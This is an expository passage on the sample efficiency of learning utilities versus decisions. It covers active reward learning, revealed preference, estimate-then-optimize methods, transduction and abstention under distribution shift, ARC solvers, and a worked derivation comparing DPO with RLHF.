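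Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, proved a general result of this kind. Their agent first explores its environment without any reward. It then picks out the most informative situations from its records, asks a person whether particular actions in them are good or bad, and plans a policy from the answers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most a constant times

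H × D²

where H is the number of steps in the task and D measures the complexity of the class of possible reward functions. The complexity of the environment doesn't appear in the formula, and neither does the accuracy that the policy has to reach. Standard reinforcement learning has to look up the reward in a number of situations that grows with both.

The guarantee requires that each reward be either good or bad, that the model class contain the true pattern of the person's answers, and that those answers be more accurate than chance by a fixed margin. Kong and Yang point out that the saving also occurs in practice. In earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues, agents learned complex tasks with 100 to 1,000 questions to a person and about a million steps in their environments.

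### What a shopper's purchases reveal

Economists have long studied how to infer a utility function from purchases, which they call revealed preference. Given prices and a budget, a buyer chooses the best bundle of goods that the budget allows. The learner sees some of these purchases and must predict what the buyer will choose at new prices from the same distribution. Economists usually assume that the buyer's utility function is monotone, so more of a good is never worse, and concave, so extra amounts add less and less.

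Beigman and Vohra proved in 2006 that these assumptions are too weak for prediction. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2018), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, explain that no algorithm can guarantee non-trivial predictions for every distribution from any finite number of purchases. There are arbitrarily large sets of budgets on which the buyer's choices can vary independently, so knowing the choices on half of such a set gives no information about the other half. Without a stronger assumption, no finite amount of data is guaranteed to be enough to learn either the decisions or the utility function.

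One such assumption is that utility is linear, so each good has a fixed value per unit. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's method for this case keeps an upper and a lower bound on the ratio between the values of each pair of goods, without estimating the values themselves. Suppose a shopper buys more coffee than tea when coffee costs $6 and tea costs $4. A unit of coffee must then be worth at least 1.5 times as much as a unit of tea. If the shopper buys more tea when coffee costs $10 and tea still costs $4, the ratio is at most 2.5. These bounds predict which good the shopper will prefer whenever the ratio of coffee's price to tea's is below 1.5 or above 2.5. They don't predict the choice in between, but if such prices were common, they would probably have come up already and narrowed the range.

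For n goods, the method needs O(n² ln(n²/δ)/δ) observations to predict all but a fraction δ of purchases with confidence 1 − δ. *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences* (Balcan, Daniely and colleagues, 2014) gives a method that needs only about n/δ observations for an error rate of δ, and shows that no method can do substantially better. With ten goods and an error rate of 1%, the two formulas give about 92,000 and 1,000 observations, ignoring constant factors in both and logarithmic factors in the second.

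Balcan and colleagues also compare learning from purchases with learning from reports of how much utility various bundles give. The reports are sometimes more informative. If the learner can choose its own questions and must find a linear utility function exactly, it needs about d reports, one for each good, but up to about nd purchases, where n is the number of bits needed to write down the values. It can need more purchases because each one only shows how some values compare.

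When goods are useful only in fixed proportions, learning from purchases takes less data than learning from reports of utility. If a baker's recipe takes two eggs for every cup of flour, one shopping basket reveals the recipe, since the baker won't pay for eggs that would go to waste. The amount of cake a pantry could produce depends only on its scarcest ingredient, so a learner given reports of that amount for randomly chosen pantries may need about d/ε of them to learn what a constant number of purchases would reveal.

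Another way to make prediction possible is to restrict the decisions themselves. Beigman and Vohra showed that a learner can predict purchases if a small change in prices never changes them by much. More precisely, purchases must satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits their change to at most L times the change in prices and income. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, state a bound on the number of observations that is enough to bring the average error below ε with probability 1 − δ:

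O( (1/ε²) × [ ln²(1/ε) × (L/ε)^(ℓ+1) + ln(1/δ) ] )

where ℓ is the number of goods. The proof never uses the assumption that the buyer has a utility function, so the bound also covers shoppers whose purchases no utility function could explain.

This generality requires much more data. Halving ε multiplies the main term of the Lipschitz bound by about 2^(ℓ+3), which is 128 for four goods and 8,192 for ten. With linear utility, halving the error rate only doubles the data. The two kinds of error aren't quite the same, and the Lipschitz bound gives a sufficient amount of data, which may be more than necessary. Still, the comparison shows how much data a simple and correct assumption about utility can save.

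### Why it can pay to estimate first

Vapnik advised against solving a more general problem on the way to the one that matters. The best counterexamples come from problems in which the direct and indirect methods use the same model. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, studied decisions such as how to route a vehicle when travel times are uncertain. The estimate-then-optimize method predicts travel times as accurately as possible, then picks the route with the shortest predicted time. End-to-end training adjusts the same model to pick the routes that would have been fastest on past data, even if its predictions are poor. End-to-end training is closer to Vapnik's advice, and most researchers working on such problems had favoured it.

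Their simplest example can be retold as a trading problem. Each day a trader sees a signal x between −1 and 1, then either buys or sells one share. The price then changes by x dollars on average, with random noise of about $1. The trader knows that the average change is x − θ but doesn't know that θ is 0, so the trader buys when x is above the estimated θ and sells otherwise. An estimate that is off by e costs only e²/2 dollars a day on average, because it causes wrong trades only when x is close to 0, where the expected loss from a wrong trade is small.

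Estimate-then-optimize sets θ to the average gap between the signals and the price changes. Its expected regret after n days is 1/(2n) dollars a day, or half a cent a day after 100 days. End-to-end training picks the θ that would have made the most money so far. In simulations, its regret fell roughly in proportion to n^(−2/3). Cutting regret to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much data with estimate-then-optimize and about 32 times as much with end-to-end training.

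The difference comes from days with strong signals. On a day with a signal of 0.9, the price change is as good a clue to θ as on any other day, and estimate-then-optimize uses it. But every θ below 0.9 would have led to the same trade, so end-to-end training can't use that day to choose among them.

Hu and colleagues proved that the gap is not peculiar to this example. Let α describe how rare near-ties are, so that the chance of the best option leading by less than some small amount δ shrinks like δ^α. If the model is right and has a fixed number of parameters, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, regret falls at least as fast as

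n^(−(1+α)/2) for estimate-then-optimize

n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for end-to-end training

In the trading problem, α is 1, so the rates are n^(−1) and n^(−2/3). If near-ties can be arbitrarily common, α is 0 and both rates are n^(−1/2). Hu and colleagues also proved that no method can beat the second rate in general if the only prior knowledge it uses is which policies are possible. Knowing the form of the underlying quantities can therefore reduce the data needed, even when only the decisions matter.

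But estimate-then-optimize needs a formula of the right form. Suppose the price still falls in line with negative signals but rises by three times any positive signal. The best trades are the same as before, and θ = 0 still produces all of them. But the formula x − θ now fits the price changes best when θ is −0.5, so estimate-then-optimize will buy when the signal is between −0.5 and 0, and lose an average of 12.5 cents a day however much data it gets. End-to-end training will settle on θ = 0.

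Hu and colleagues saw the same reversal in a simulated routing problem with 40 road segments, whose costs were fifth-degree polynomials of five features. When both methods used the correct polynomial terms, estimate-then-optimize had lower regret. When both used a plain linear model, end-to-end training won, though its routes were still poor. A flexible model that could approximate the polynomials without containing them made estimate-then-optimize almost as good as the correct model did, and better than end-to-end training. (Exact end-to-end training was too slow to run, so a standard approximation stood in for it.)

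*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to nonlinear problems and adds a method with no model, which makes whatever decision would have been best on past data. If the model is right and data are plentiful, estimate-then-optimize does best and the method without a model does worst. For any given amount of regret, the better method is no more likely than the worse one to exceed it. If the model is wrong, the order is reversed.

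Both effects appear when a newsagent decides how many papers to order. If an unsold paper costs as much as a missed sale, the best order is the median of demand. The method without a model orders the median of past demand. If demand follows a bell curve, its median equals its mean, and the average of past demand estimates both more precisely than the median of past demand does. The method without a model then needs about 57% more days of data to do equally well. But if demand is skewed, with a mean of 100 and a median of 69, a newsagent who fits a bell curve will keep ordering about 100 papers instead of 69, however much data they collect.

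These results limit Vapnik's advice but don't overturn it. In his example, the general method had to estimate far more coefficients than the direct one, while each of the trader's methods has a single unknown. Estimating first helps when it adds few unknowns and its formula is right or flexible enough. Hu and colleagues suggest that learning a policy directly may be more practical when the objective is nonlinear, because the estimate would then have to cover the whole distribution of outcomes. No formula for human values is known to be right, so the results for wrong models are probably more relevant to alignment. However, the routing experiment suggests that a flexible utility model could avoid much of the loss.

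### Learning only what the choice depends on

A learner can also save data by estimating only the parts of the utility function that could change its decision. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot has time for four moves and doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

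Their method keeps a range of plausible reward functions and computes the best policy for each of several. It finds the two policies whose difference in value is most uncertain, then chooses the question that would reveal most about that difference. A policy's value is the sum of every situation's reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that situation. If both policies visit a situation equally often, its reward doesn't affect the difference, so there is no reason to ask about it.

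In one test, a simulated robot had to move down a corridor and stop at a goal, with a computer program standing in for the human judge. After 20 questions, the method's regret was 2.4 for one robot body and 2.2 for another. Three standard ways of choosing questions had regrets of 11.8 to 13.3 for the first body and 15 to 17.5 for the second. The better policies didn't necessarily come from a reward model that was more accurate overall. The method took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the others. On standard simulated tasks it learned faster on average, but in a few of them it did worse than choosing questions at random.

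Lindner and colleagues warn that a method designed to find a good policy in one environment may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalizes to others. For example, the robot that skipped the question about pears won't have learned how valuable they are when one comes within reach. The researchers suggest choosing questions that lead to good policies across a whole distribution of environments.

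Sometimes there is too little data even to find the best decisions. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) examines what a learner can still establish in that case, using the example of a treatment that helps some types of patient and harms others. The hardest problem is to find the optimal policy, which treats exactly the types who benefit. An easier one is to find an improving policy, which does better than both treating everyone and treating no one. The easiest is to determine whether an improving policy exists.

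For the optimal policy, the learner has to know whether the treatment helps or harms every single type. With k types, noise of at most σ and effects of at least τ, it is enough to have

8σ² ln(2k/δ) / τ²

observations of each type with the treatment and as many without it, where δ is the allowed chance of failure. No method can need much less in general. If the weakest effect is a tenth of the others, the requirement grows a hundredfold, all for the sake of the patients for whom the decision matters least. If one type has no effect at all, no amount of data will be enough to make the learner confident about it. An improving policy avoids this problem, because the learner can leave the doubtful types alone. It needs to be sure of only one type that the treatment helps and one that it harms.

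The learner may be able to show that an improving policy exists without identifying any type that benefits. Pooling results across many types may reveal a pattern too faint to detect in any one of them. Bastani and colleagues construct cases in which one observation of each type with and without treatment is enough to show that an improving policy exists, while the number needed to find one grows with k. They proved this only for methods that, if they treat one type, also treat every type with at least as strong evidence of benefit. The growth is also very slow, because the factor that depends on k stays below the sixteenth root of k, which is about 2.4 for a million types.

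## What is gained by predicting only the cases at hand?

In strict transduction, the learner gets the unlabelled test cases along with the labelled training cases, and has to label only those test cases.

### How test cases can change an answer

Suppose a biologist sorts beetles of two species by length. One labelled beetle of species A is 10 mm long and one of species B is 20 mm long. An ordinary learner might put the cutoff halfway, at 15 mm, and would then always label a 16 mm beetle as species B.

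A transductive learner also looks at the rest of the batch. If it assumes that each species forms a cluster, it can put the boundary in the widest gap between neighbouring lengths, counting the two labelled beetles:

| Unlabelled beetles (mm) | Widest gap | Label of the 16 mm beetle |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 19, 21 | 16 to 19 | A |
| 9, 11, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 | 11 to 15 | B |

No single cutoff gives both answers. The drawback of predicting only the cases at hand is that the learner has to start again when another beetle arrives, and the new beetle may change the labels of the others.

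### How much data it saves

If the training and test cases come from the same distribution, transduction (predicting only the cases at hand) saves very little data in general. Dughmi (2025), in *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)*, describes a version with a single test case. An adversary picks n labelled cases, one label is hidden at random, and the learner must predict it.

For example, the cases might be points on a map, with the positive ones lying inside an unknown upright rectangle. The learner draws the smallest rectangle around the positive points it can see. It makes a mistake only if the hidden point is positive and lies outside the rectangle it drew. At most four points, one for each edge, would lie outside if hidden, so with 100 points the chance of error is at most 4%.

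Dughmi compares this game with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of learning a rule for new cases. If some rule in the learner's class fits the data perfectly, the two tasks need essentially the same amount of data. One half of the proof is that when all n cases come from the same distribution, the case with the hidden label is no different from a new one, so a learner that predicts the hidden label well also labels new cases well. If no rule fits perfectly, predicting the hidden label may need more data than PAC learning, by a factor of up to about 1/ε for an error of ε. Dughmi and co-authors have ruled out this gap for problems with two labels and conjecture that it can be closed more generally.

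With one test case, the equivalence isn't very surprising, since a procedure that can label any single case amounts to a rule. But a large batch of test cases doesn't help in the worst case either. In *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification*, Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz (2016) studied problems with two labels, a perfectly fitting rule and at least as many test cases as training cases. They proved that no transductive learner can guarantee an error below a constant times d/m. Here m is the number of labelled cases and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary learners that ignore the test cases can match this limit.

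An early experiment was no more encouraging. In *Learning by Transduction* (1998), Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik trained two methods on 800 handwritten digits to tell 2s from 7s. On 100 test digits, the transductive method made five errors and the ordinary method made one. They had designed the transductive method to measure the confidence of each answer, and it sometimes chose the answer with the better confidence score over the more likely one.

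Transduction helps in some other settings. When the number of possible labels is huge, methods that pick a rule from the given class can fail completely on learnable problems. All the general-purpose learners Dughmi knows of for such problems rely on transduction.

Knowing the cases in advance also helps when they arrive one at a time. Suppose a learner predicts whether a traveller will accept each of a series of prices, and sees the traveller's response after each prediction. An adversary can keep naming prices within the range that is still undecided, and the learner may be wrong every time. But if the learner starts with a list of all 1,000 prices, only 1,001 cutoffs lead to different answers. If it always predicts the answer given by most of the cutoffs that still fit, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most nine mistakes. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM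 Oracle Calls* (2025) gives a general bound of order d log T mistakes over T known cases. Even with the list, though, a learner can still make about log D mistakes if the best learner without it can make up to D, as *A Trichotomy for Transductive Online Learning* (2023) shows.

### What unlabelled cases are evidence of

The transductive biologist does better only if each species forms one cluster, and unlabelled beetles can't confirm that, however many there are. The statistician Ya'acov Ritov makes this criticism in *On the trasductive arguments in statistics*, which uses "transduction" more broadly for inferences that go beyond what the data can support. Ritov cites a result that, for standard kinds of estimate, knowing the exact distribution of the inputs doesn't make it any easier to estimate how the labels depend on them. Any benefit comes from assuming a link between the input distribution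 and that dependence.

One of Ritov's examples compares the strength of the lenses patients need with the strength of the lenses they wear. The two numbers are nearly always close, so a method that simplifies the unlabelled data will keep their average and discard the difference. But if the goal is to predict headaches, the small difference is probably what matters. Similarly, a developer could learn from a million unlabelled prompts what people ask a chatbot about, but not which answers they prefer.

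Ritov's remedy is to use the unlabelled data to generate candidate rules and the labelled data to choose among them. In the first batch of beetles, the candidates might be the halfway cutoff of 15 mm and a cutoff of 17.5 mm in the middle of the gap. A few labelled beetles between those lengths would be enough to choose between the two. If the clusters were misleading, the biologist would have lost little by considering them.

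### Declining to answer when the cases change

Unlabelled test cases are more valuable when they may come from a different distribution than the training data. No learner can then be right about every case, since some may be unlike anything it was trained on. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, therefore let the learner abstain. Their learner has to see the test cases before deciding where to abstain, because otherwise an adversary could find one case that it gets wrong and fill the test set with copies.

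Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Pick a rule h that fits all the training cases.
2. Among the test cases that h still answers, look for disagreement. Find another rule that also fits all the training cases but differs from h on more than a fraction ε of the test set.
3. If there is such a rule, abstain wherever it differs from h, and go back to step 2. If there is none, use h to answer the rest.

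Suppose the traveller values two hours at $60, and a learner that has seen only offers at $20 and $200 has settled on a cutoff of $110, with ε at 5%. A new batch has 100 offers, 20 of which cost $100. A cutoff of $60 fits the training data equally well but differs from $110 on those 20 offers, so the learner abstains between $60 and $110. Every cutoff that fits the training data gives the same answer on each of the other 80 offers, and the learner answers them correctly. If only one offer in the batch had cost $100, the learner would have accepted it by mistake, because the method tolerates a small share of errors.

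The method works because the true rule is always one of the candidates in step 2. If h were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test set, the true rule would differ from h on those cases, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The learner does not have to identify the true rule.

For n labelled training cases, n unlabelled test cases and a chance of failure of at most δ, let

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

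With ε set to this value, the learner answers wrongly on at most a fraction 2ε\* of cases from the test distribution and abstains on at most a fraction ε\* of cases from the training distribution. For a single cutoff (d = 1), with 100,000 cases from each distribution and δ = 1%, these limits are about 6.4% and 3.2%. A hundred times as much data reduces both to about a ninth. If the training and test distributions were the same, the error bound would fall almost a hundredfold, since it would shrink roughly like d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the slower rate of √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes of rules.

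No fixed limit on abstentions can hold for every test distribution, because the right response to entirely new cases may be to answer none of them. The share of test cases on which the learner abstains is at most ε\* plus the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn one into the other. If 30% of the test cases are of a new kind and the rest are as before, the learner abstains on at most about 33%.

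The guarantee assumes that the relation between cases and correct labels hasn't changed, so it doesn't cover a traveller who has taken a better-paid job and now values an hour at $80. It also counts all errors equally, so a 6% error rate could do very little harm or a great deal. And it requires some rule in the class to fit perfectly. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of both distributions, no learner can in general get the combined rate of errors and abstentions much below the square root of that, about 10%, ignoring constant factors.

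### Faster methods and longer tasks

Rejectron needs a subroutine that finds the best-fitting rule, which can be extremely slow even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the problem easier by letting the learner reject the whole test set. The learner must have low error on the test distribution if it accepts, and it must almost always accept if the distribution hasn't changed. One of their methods compares averages, variances and similar statistics of the training and test inputs, and rejects if they differ. This method runs reasonably fast for several standard classes, such as decision trees, when the training inputs follow a simple known distribution. For some other classes, checking for a shift takes far longer than ordinary learning.

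Such a test can reject a whole test set because of a tiny change. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents tests that accept moderate changes, and the first methods for abstaining case by case whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the number of attributes. Both remove regions where nearly all the points are outliers.

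*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) quantifies how answering more cases can lead to more errors. For a chosen number R, the learner abstains on at most roughly 1/R of cases from the training distribution, but its error rate on the test distribution can include up to R times its training error. With R at 20, it abstains on at most about 5% of training cases, and a training error of 1% could become 20% in the test. This can happen because a kind of case that was rare in training may be common in the test, and a learner that seldom abstains has to answer it anyway.

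A similar trade-off applies when cases arrive one at a time and an adversary inserts some of them. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that over a million cases, a learner can't keep both its wrong answers and its needless abstentions below about 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

These methods label separate cases. An agent that acts over many steps has a harder problem, because one bad action can lead it into situations the training data never covered. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) considers a learner that has recordings of an expert's actions in one environment but can see only which situations the expert passes through in another. For example, a developer might have steering data from cars in one city but only dashcam footage from another.

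The learner follows one policy that fits the recorded actions and compares it with a small set of others that also fit. It stops as soon as any of those would act differently. With n recordings from each environment and N candidate policies, the chance of stopping in the original environment shrinks like √(log N / n), ignoring smaller factors. The regret relative to the expert in the new environment, as a share of the largest possible total cost, shrinks at the same rate.

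The learner gets this guarantee without ever seeing the costs, so until it stops, it can act almost as well as the expert in a changed environment, even without a utility function. But the regret covers only what happens before it stops, so the guarantee is more useful for a car that can pull over than for an aircraft in mid-flight.

### Writing a program or giving the answer

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the small language model Llama 3.1 8B to solve ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. One wrote a program that expressed the puzzle's rule, and the other predicted the answer directly. They solved mostly different puzzles, and retraining them from different random starting points hardly changed which puzzles each could solve, so the difference wasn't luck. The program writer was better at counting puzzles, for instance, while the direct network was better at judging whether a shape was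 more horizontal or vertical.

Li and colleagues combined the two in a simple way. A program can be run on the puzzle's examples, so they used the program writer's answer if one of its programs reproduced them all, and the direct network's answer otherwise. (About 9% of the programs that passed this check still gave a wrong answer.) With a larger training set of 400,000 problems, they got these results on 400 public puzzles:

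| Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Program writer, 20,000 attempts per puzzle | 38% |
| Direct network | 29% |
| Direct network with test-time training | 39% |
| Direct network with test-time training and reranking | 43% |
| Program writer combined with the last of these | 56.75% |
| Average person | 60.2% |

Reranking means choosing the answer to which the network assigns the highest probability across several altered versions of the puzzle. The full system needed too much compute for the official competition, where a reduced version solved 19% of the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* reports that the best entries using only one approach scored around 40% and that all the top scores came from combining approaches.

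Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited training data, both networks should converge on the same answers. The advantage of combining them therefore comes from differences in what each learns easily from limited data.

Test-time training adjusts the network to one puzzle before the network predicts the missing grid. The solver briefly trains the network on altered copies of the puzzle's own examples, such as rotated or recoloured grids. The adjustments are used only for that puzzle, so the method is close to transduction in the strict sense, but most of the new information comes from labelled examples. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), test-time training raised accuracy on real ARC puzzles, and the gain disappeared when the examples were paired with wrong answers.

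Visual puzzle solvers, including *TraceViT* (2026), still use the technique, but the highest scores now come from other kinds of systems. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that by December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, a general language model that reasons at length about each puzzle, had solved 90.5% of the original ARC puzzles. It solved 54.2% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, at $15.72 per puzzle.

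Smaller open models can also reason at length, within limits. The ARC-AGI-2 competition allows each entry twelve hours on four graphics processors. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that this gives the open model Qwen3.8-27B about 62,000 tokens, or fragments of text, per test grid, which is enough for one long attempt at each grid but not a second of the same length.

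## How does direct preference optimization do without a reward model, and when does that change the result?

For language models, choosing between learning decisions and learning a utility function mostly means choosing between two training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to people's preferences, then trains the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same preferences in one step. In theory the two methods can produce the same policy, but the proof relies on conditions that real models only partly meet.

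### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer prompts reasonably well, usually because developers have fine-tuned it on example answers. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one in each pair.

In the first stage, developers train a reward model r, a network that scores an answer y to a prompt x. They adjust it to maximize the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the recorded choices. The network is often a copy of the starting model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

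In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The goal is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers that π gives. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and it grows as the policy moves towards answers that the starting model rarely gives. The number β sets the price of moving away. (It is not the β of Boltzmann rationality.)

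According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops the model from giving a single high-scoring answer every time. RLHF takes a lot of computation because developers have to train several networks and have the language model write new answers throughout the second stage.

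### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO comes from working the second stage backwards. The derivation has four steps.

1. For any reward function r, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

   π\*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

   where Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best because the objective can be rewritten as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*), averaged over prompts. Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π\*.
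2. Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a language model, since there are far too many possible answers. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

   r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

3. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels.
4. This leaves a formula for people's choices that contains no separate reward function:

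   P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))), where s(y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

   DPO adjusts π until this formula gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability.

The score s(y) is the model's implicit reward. It is positive for answers that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers and β is 1:

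| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Starting probability × e^reward | Best probability | log(best / starting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.79, which is Z, and dividing each entry by Z gives the best probabilities. The last column contains the implicit rewards, each of which is lower than the true reward by log Z, or 1.03. A larger β would penalize leaving the starting model more heavily and keep the policy closer to it. Answer C would get a probability of 0.35 with β at 2 and 0.80 with β at 0.5.

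DPO goes through the table from right to left. In a large enough set of comparisons, people prefer B to A 73% of the time and C to A 88% of the time. Only the policy in the fifth column has implicit rewards that reproduce these figures. So DPO still learns a utility function, but stores it in the language model's own probabilities, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

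Rafailov and colleagues prove that direct preference optimization loses nothing in principle by doing without a separate reward model. If the policy can take any form, its implicit reward can match any reward function except for an amount that is the same for every answer to a given prompt, which doesn't affect the best policy.

During training, each comparison makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. All implicit rewards start at zero, so every comparison starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 if the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 if it is 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

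### Answers missing from the data

Now suppose nobody ever compares answer C with anything. The remaining data show that people prefer B to A 73% of the time, so DPO needs B's implicit reward to be 1 higher than A's. This fixes the ratio of their probabilities at 1.63 to 1 but leaves C's probability completely open:

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.380 | 0.620 | 0 |
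| 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.990 |

All three policies have the same DPO loss. If C is a terrible answer, the last policy performs very badly, but the training objective doesn't penalize it.

The data don't determine a reward model's score for C either, but RLHF limits how much this can affect C's probability. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 1, and developers restrict its scores to between −2 and 2. The best policy for those scores then gives C a probability between 2% and 53%. The second stage of RLHF applies the penalty to answers that the language model itself writes, so the model is penalized if it starts to give C too often. In DPO, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the penalty is only implicit in the loss, through the starting model's probabilities. It therefore affects only answers in the data.

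In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved a theorem that explains this difference in terms of coverage, the extent to which the training data include the answers a policy might give. In their counterexample, the starting model gives only two of three possible answers. DPO learns the rewards of those two almost perfectly but slightly underestimates both. If β is 1 and each implicit reward is 0.1 too low, the probabilities of the two answers add up to only 90.5%. The other 9.5% goes to the third answer, and because the starting model never gives that answer, the KL penalty is infinite.

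To measure coverage, Song and colleagues take the largest value that π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) can reach for any policy and any answer. In the example with three answers, this number is 5, because a policy could give C every time and the starting model gives it one time in five. If ε is the average squared error of the implicit rewards on the starting model's answers, DPO falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most a constant times

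(largest ratio) × √ε

If the typical error in the implicit rewards is 0.01, the bound is 0.05 when the ratio is 5. If the starting model gives some answer only once in 10,000 times, the ratio is at least 10,000 and the bound is at least 100, which is useless when rewards run from 0 to 2. Song and colleagues call a limit on this ratio global coverage, and prove that DPO has no guarantee without it.

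RLHF has a bound of the same form, but its ratio covers only policies near the starting model. If the reward model's scores can't exceed R in size, the final policy's KL divergence from the starting model is at most 2R/β, so the ratio can leave out policies further away. This local ratio is never larger than the global one and may be much smaller. But it can still be very large, since a policy with a modest average divergence may make a few rare answers far more likely. The guarantee also depends on the limit on scores, because RLHF would fail in the same way as DPO if the reward model could give C an unlimited score.

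The theorem describes what DPO might do with answers missing from the comparisons, not what it usually does. Language models don't store a separate probability for each answer, so training on comparisons between some answers also changes the probabilities of others. Song and colleagues illustrate this with a model that describes three answers by two features, with the second answer's features halfway between those of the other two. The model starts by giving each answer a third of the time. Suppose people compare only the second and third answers, and the second has a reward 1 higher. With β at 1, DPO raises the second answer's log-probability to 1 above the third's, which also puts the first's 1 above the second's. The probabilities become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so both compared answers become less likely and the probability of the first doubles. This is the right result if the first answer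 is the best, as it would be if rewards follow the same pattern as the features.

Song and colleagues also propose a compromise called hybrid preference optimization. It uses the DPO loss but adds a KL penalty on answers that the model writes during training, which need no labels. They tested it by having a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarize Reddit posts. The KL divergence fell from 69 to 49, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%. This was still below the results of full RLHF in earlier work.

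### When both methods reach the same policy

The main equivalence result comes from *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025), which proves that the direct method and the two-stage method have the same solutions on any dataset, however small or uneven. The theorem assumes that the functions the reward model can represent are the same ones the policy can represent as implicit rewards, and that training finds the exact optimum at every stage.

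Fitting a reward model means finding the function that makes the recorded choices most likely. Since the reward and policy classes match, that function is also the implicit reward of the policy DPO would have chosen. The second stage of RLHF then looks for the best policy for this reward function and finds the same policy.

Swamy and colleagues first prove this without a starting model, replacing the penalty with a bonus for varied answers. With a starting model, their proof also requires that the language model can represent the policies that best fit the data out of all possible policies.

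The theorem and Song and colleagues' result seem to conflict because they rest on different assumptions. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit rewards, so their two classes don't match. If they limited both, or neither, the missing answer would cause equal trouble for both methods.

Swamy and colleagues add a more general argument that RLHF ought to have no advantage. A reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than its training data, and the answers that the language model writes in the second stage add none, because no person judges them. Training a reward model first can therefore only lose information. Yet experiments, including their own, have mostly favoured the two-stage method. They suspect that the reward function is often simpler than the policy and so easier to learn, just as the exit of a maze is easier to describe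 than the way to it.

### When a model can't represent the right function

Real networks are finite, so they may be unable to represent the true reward function or the best policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens in each case when data are unlimited and optimisation is exact.

A recipe can illustrate their main example. A chatbot can write the recipe in metric units, in US units or in a confusing mixture of both. The first two versions each get a reward of 1, and the mixture gets 0. The starting model writes each version a third of the time. β is 0.1, and the policy's value is its average reward minus the KL penalty.

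If both classes are rich enough, RLHF and DPO both learn to write metric recipes half the time and US recipes the other half, and almost never mix the two. This policy has a value of 0.96.

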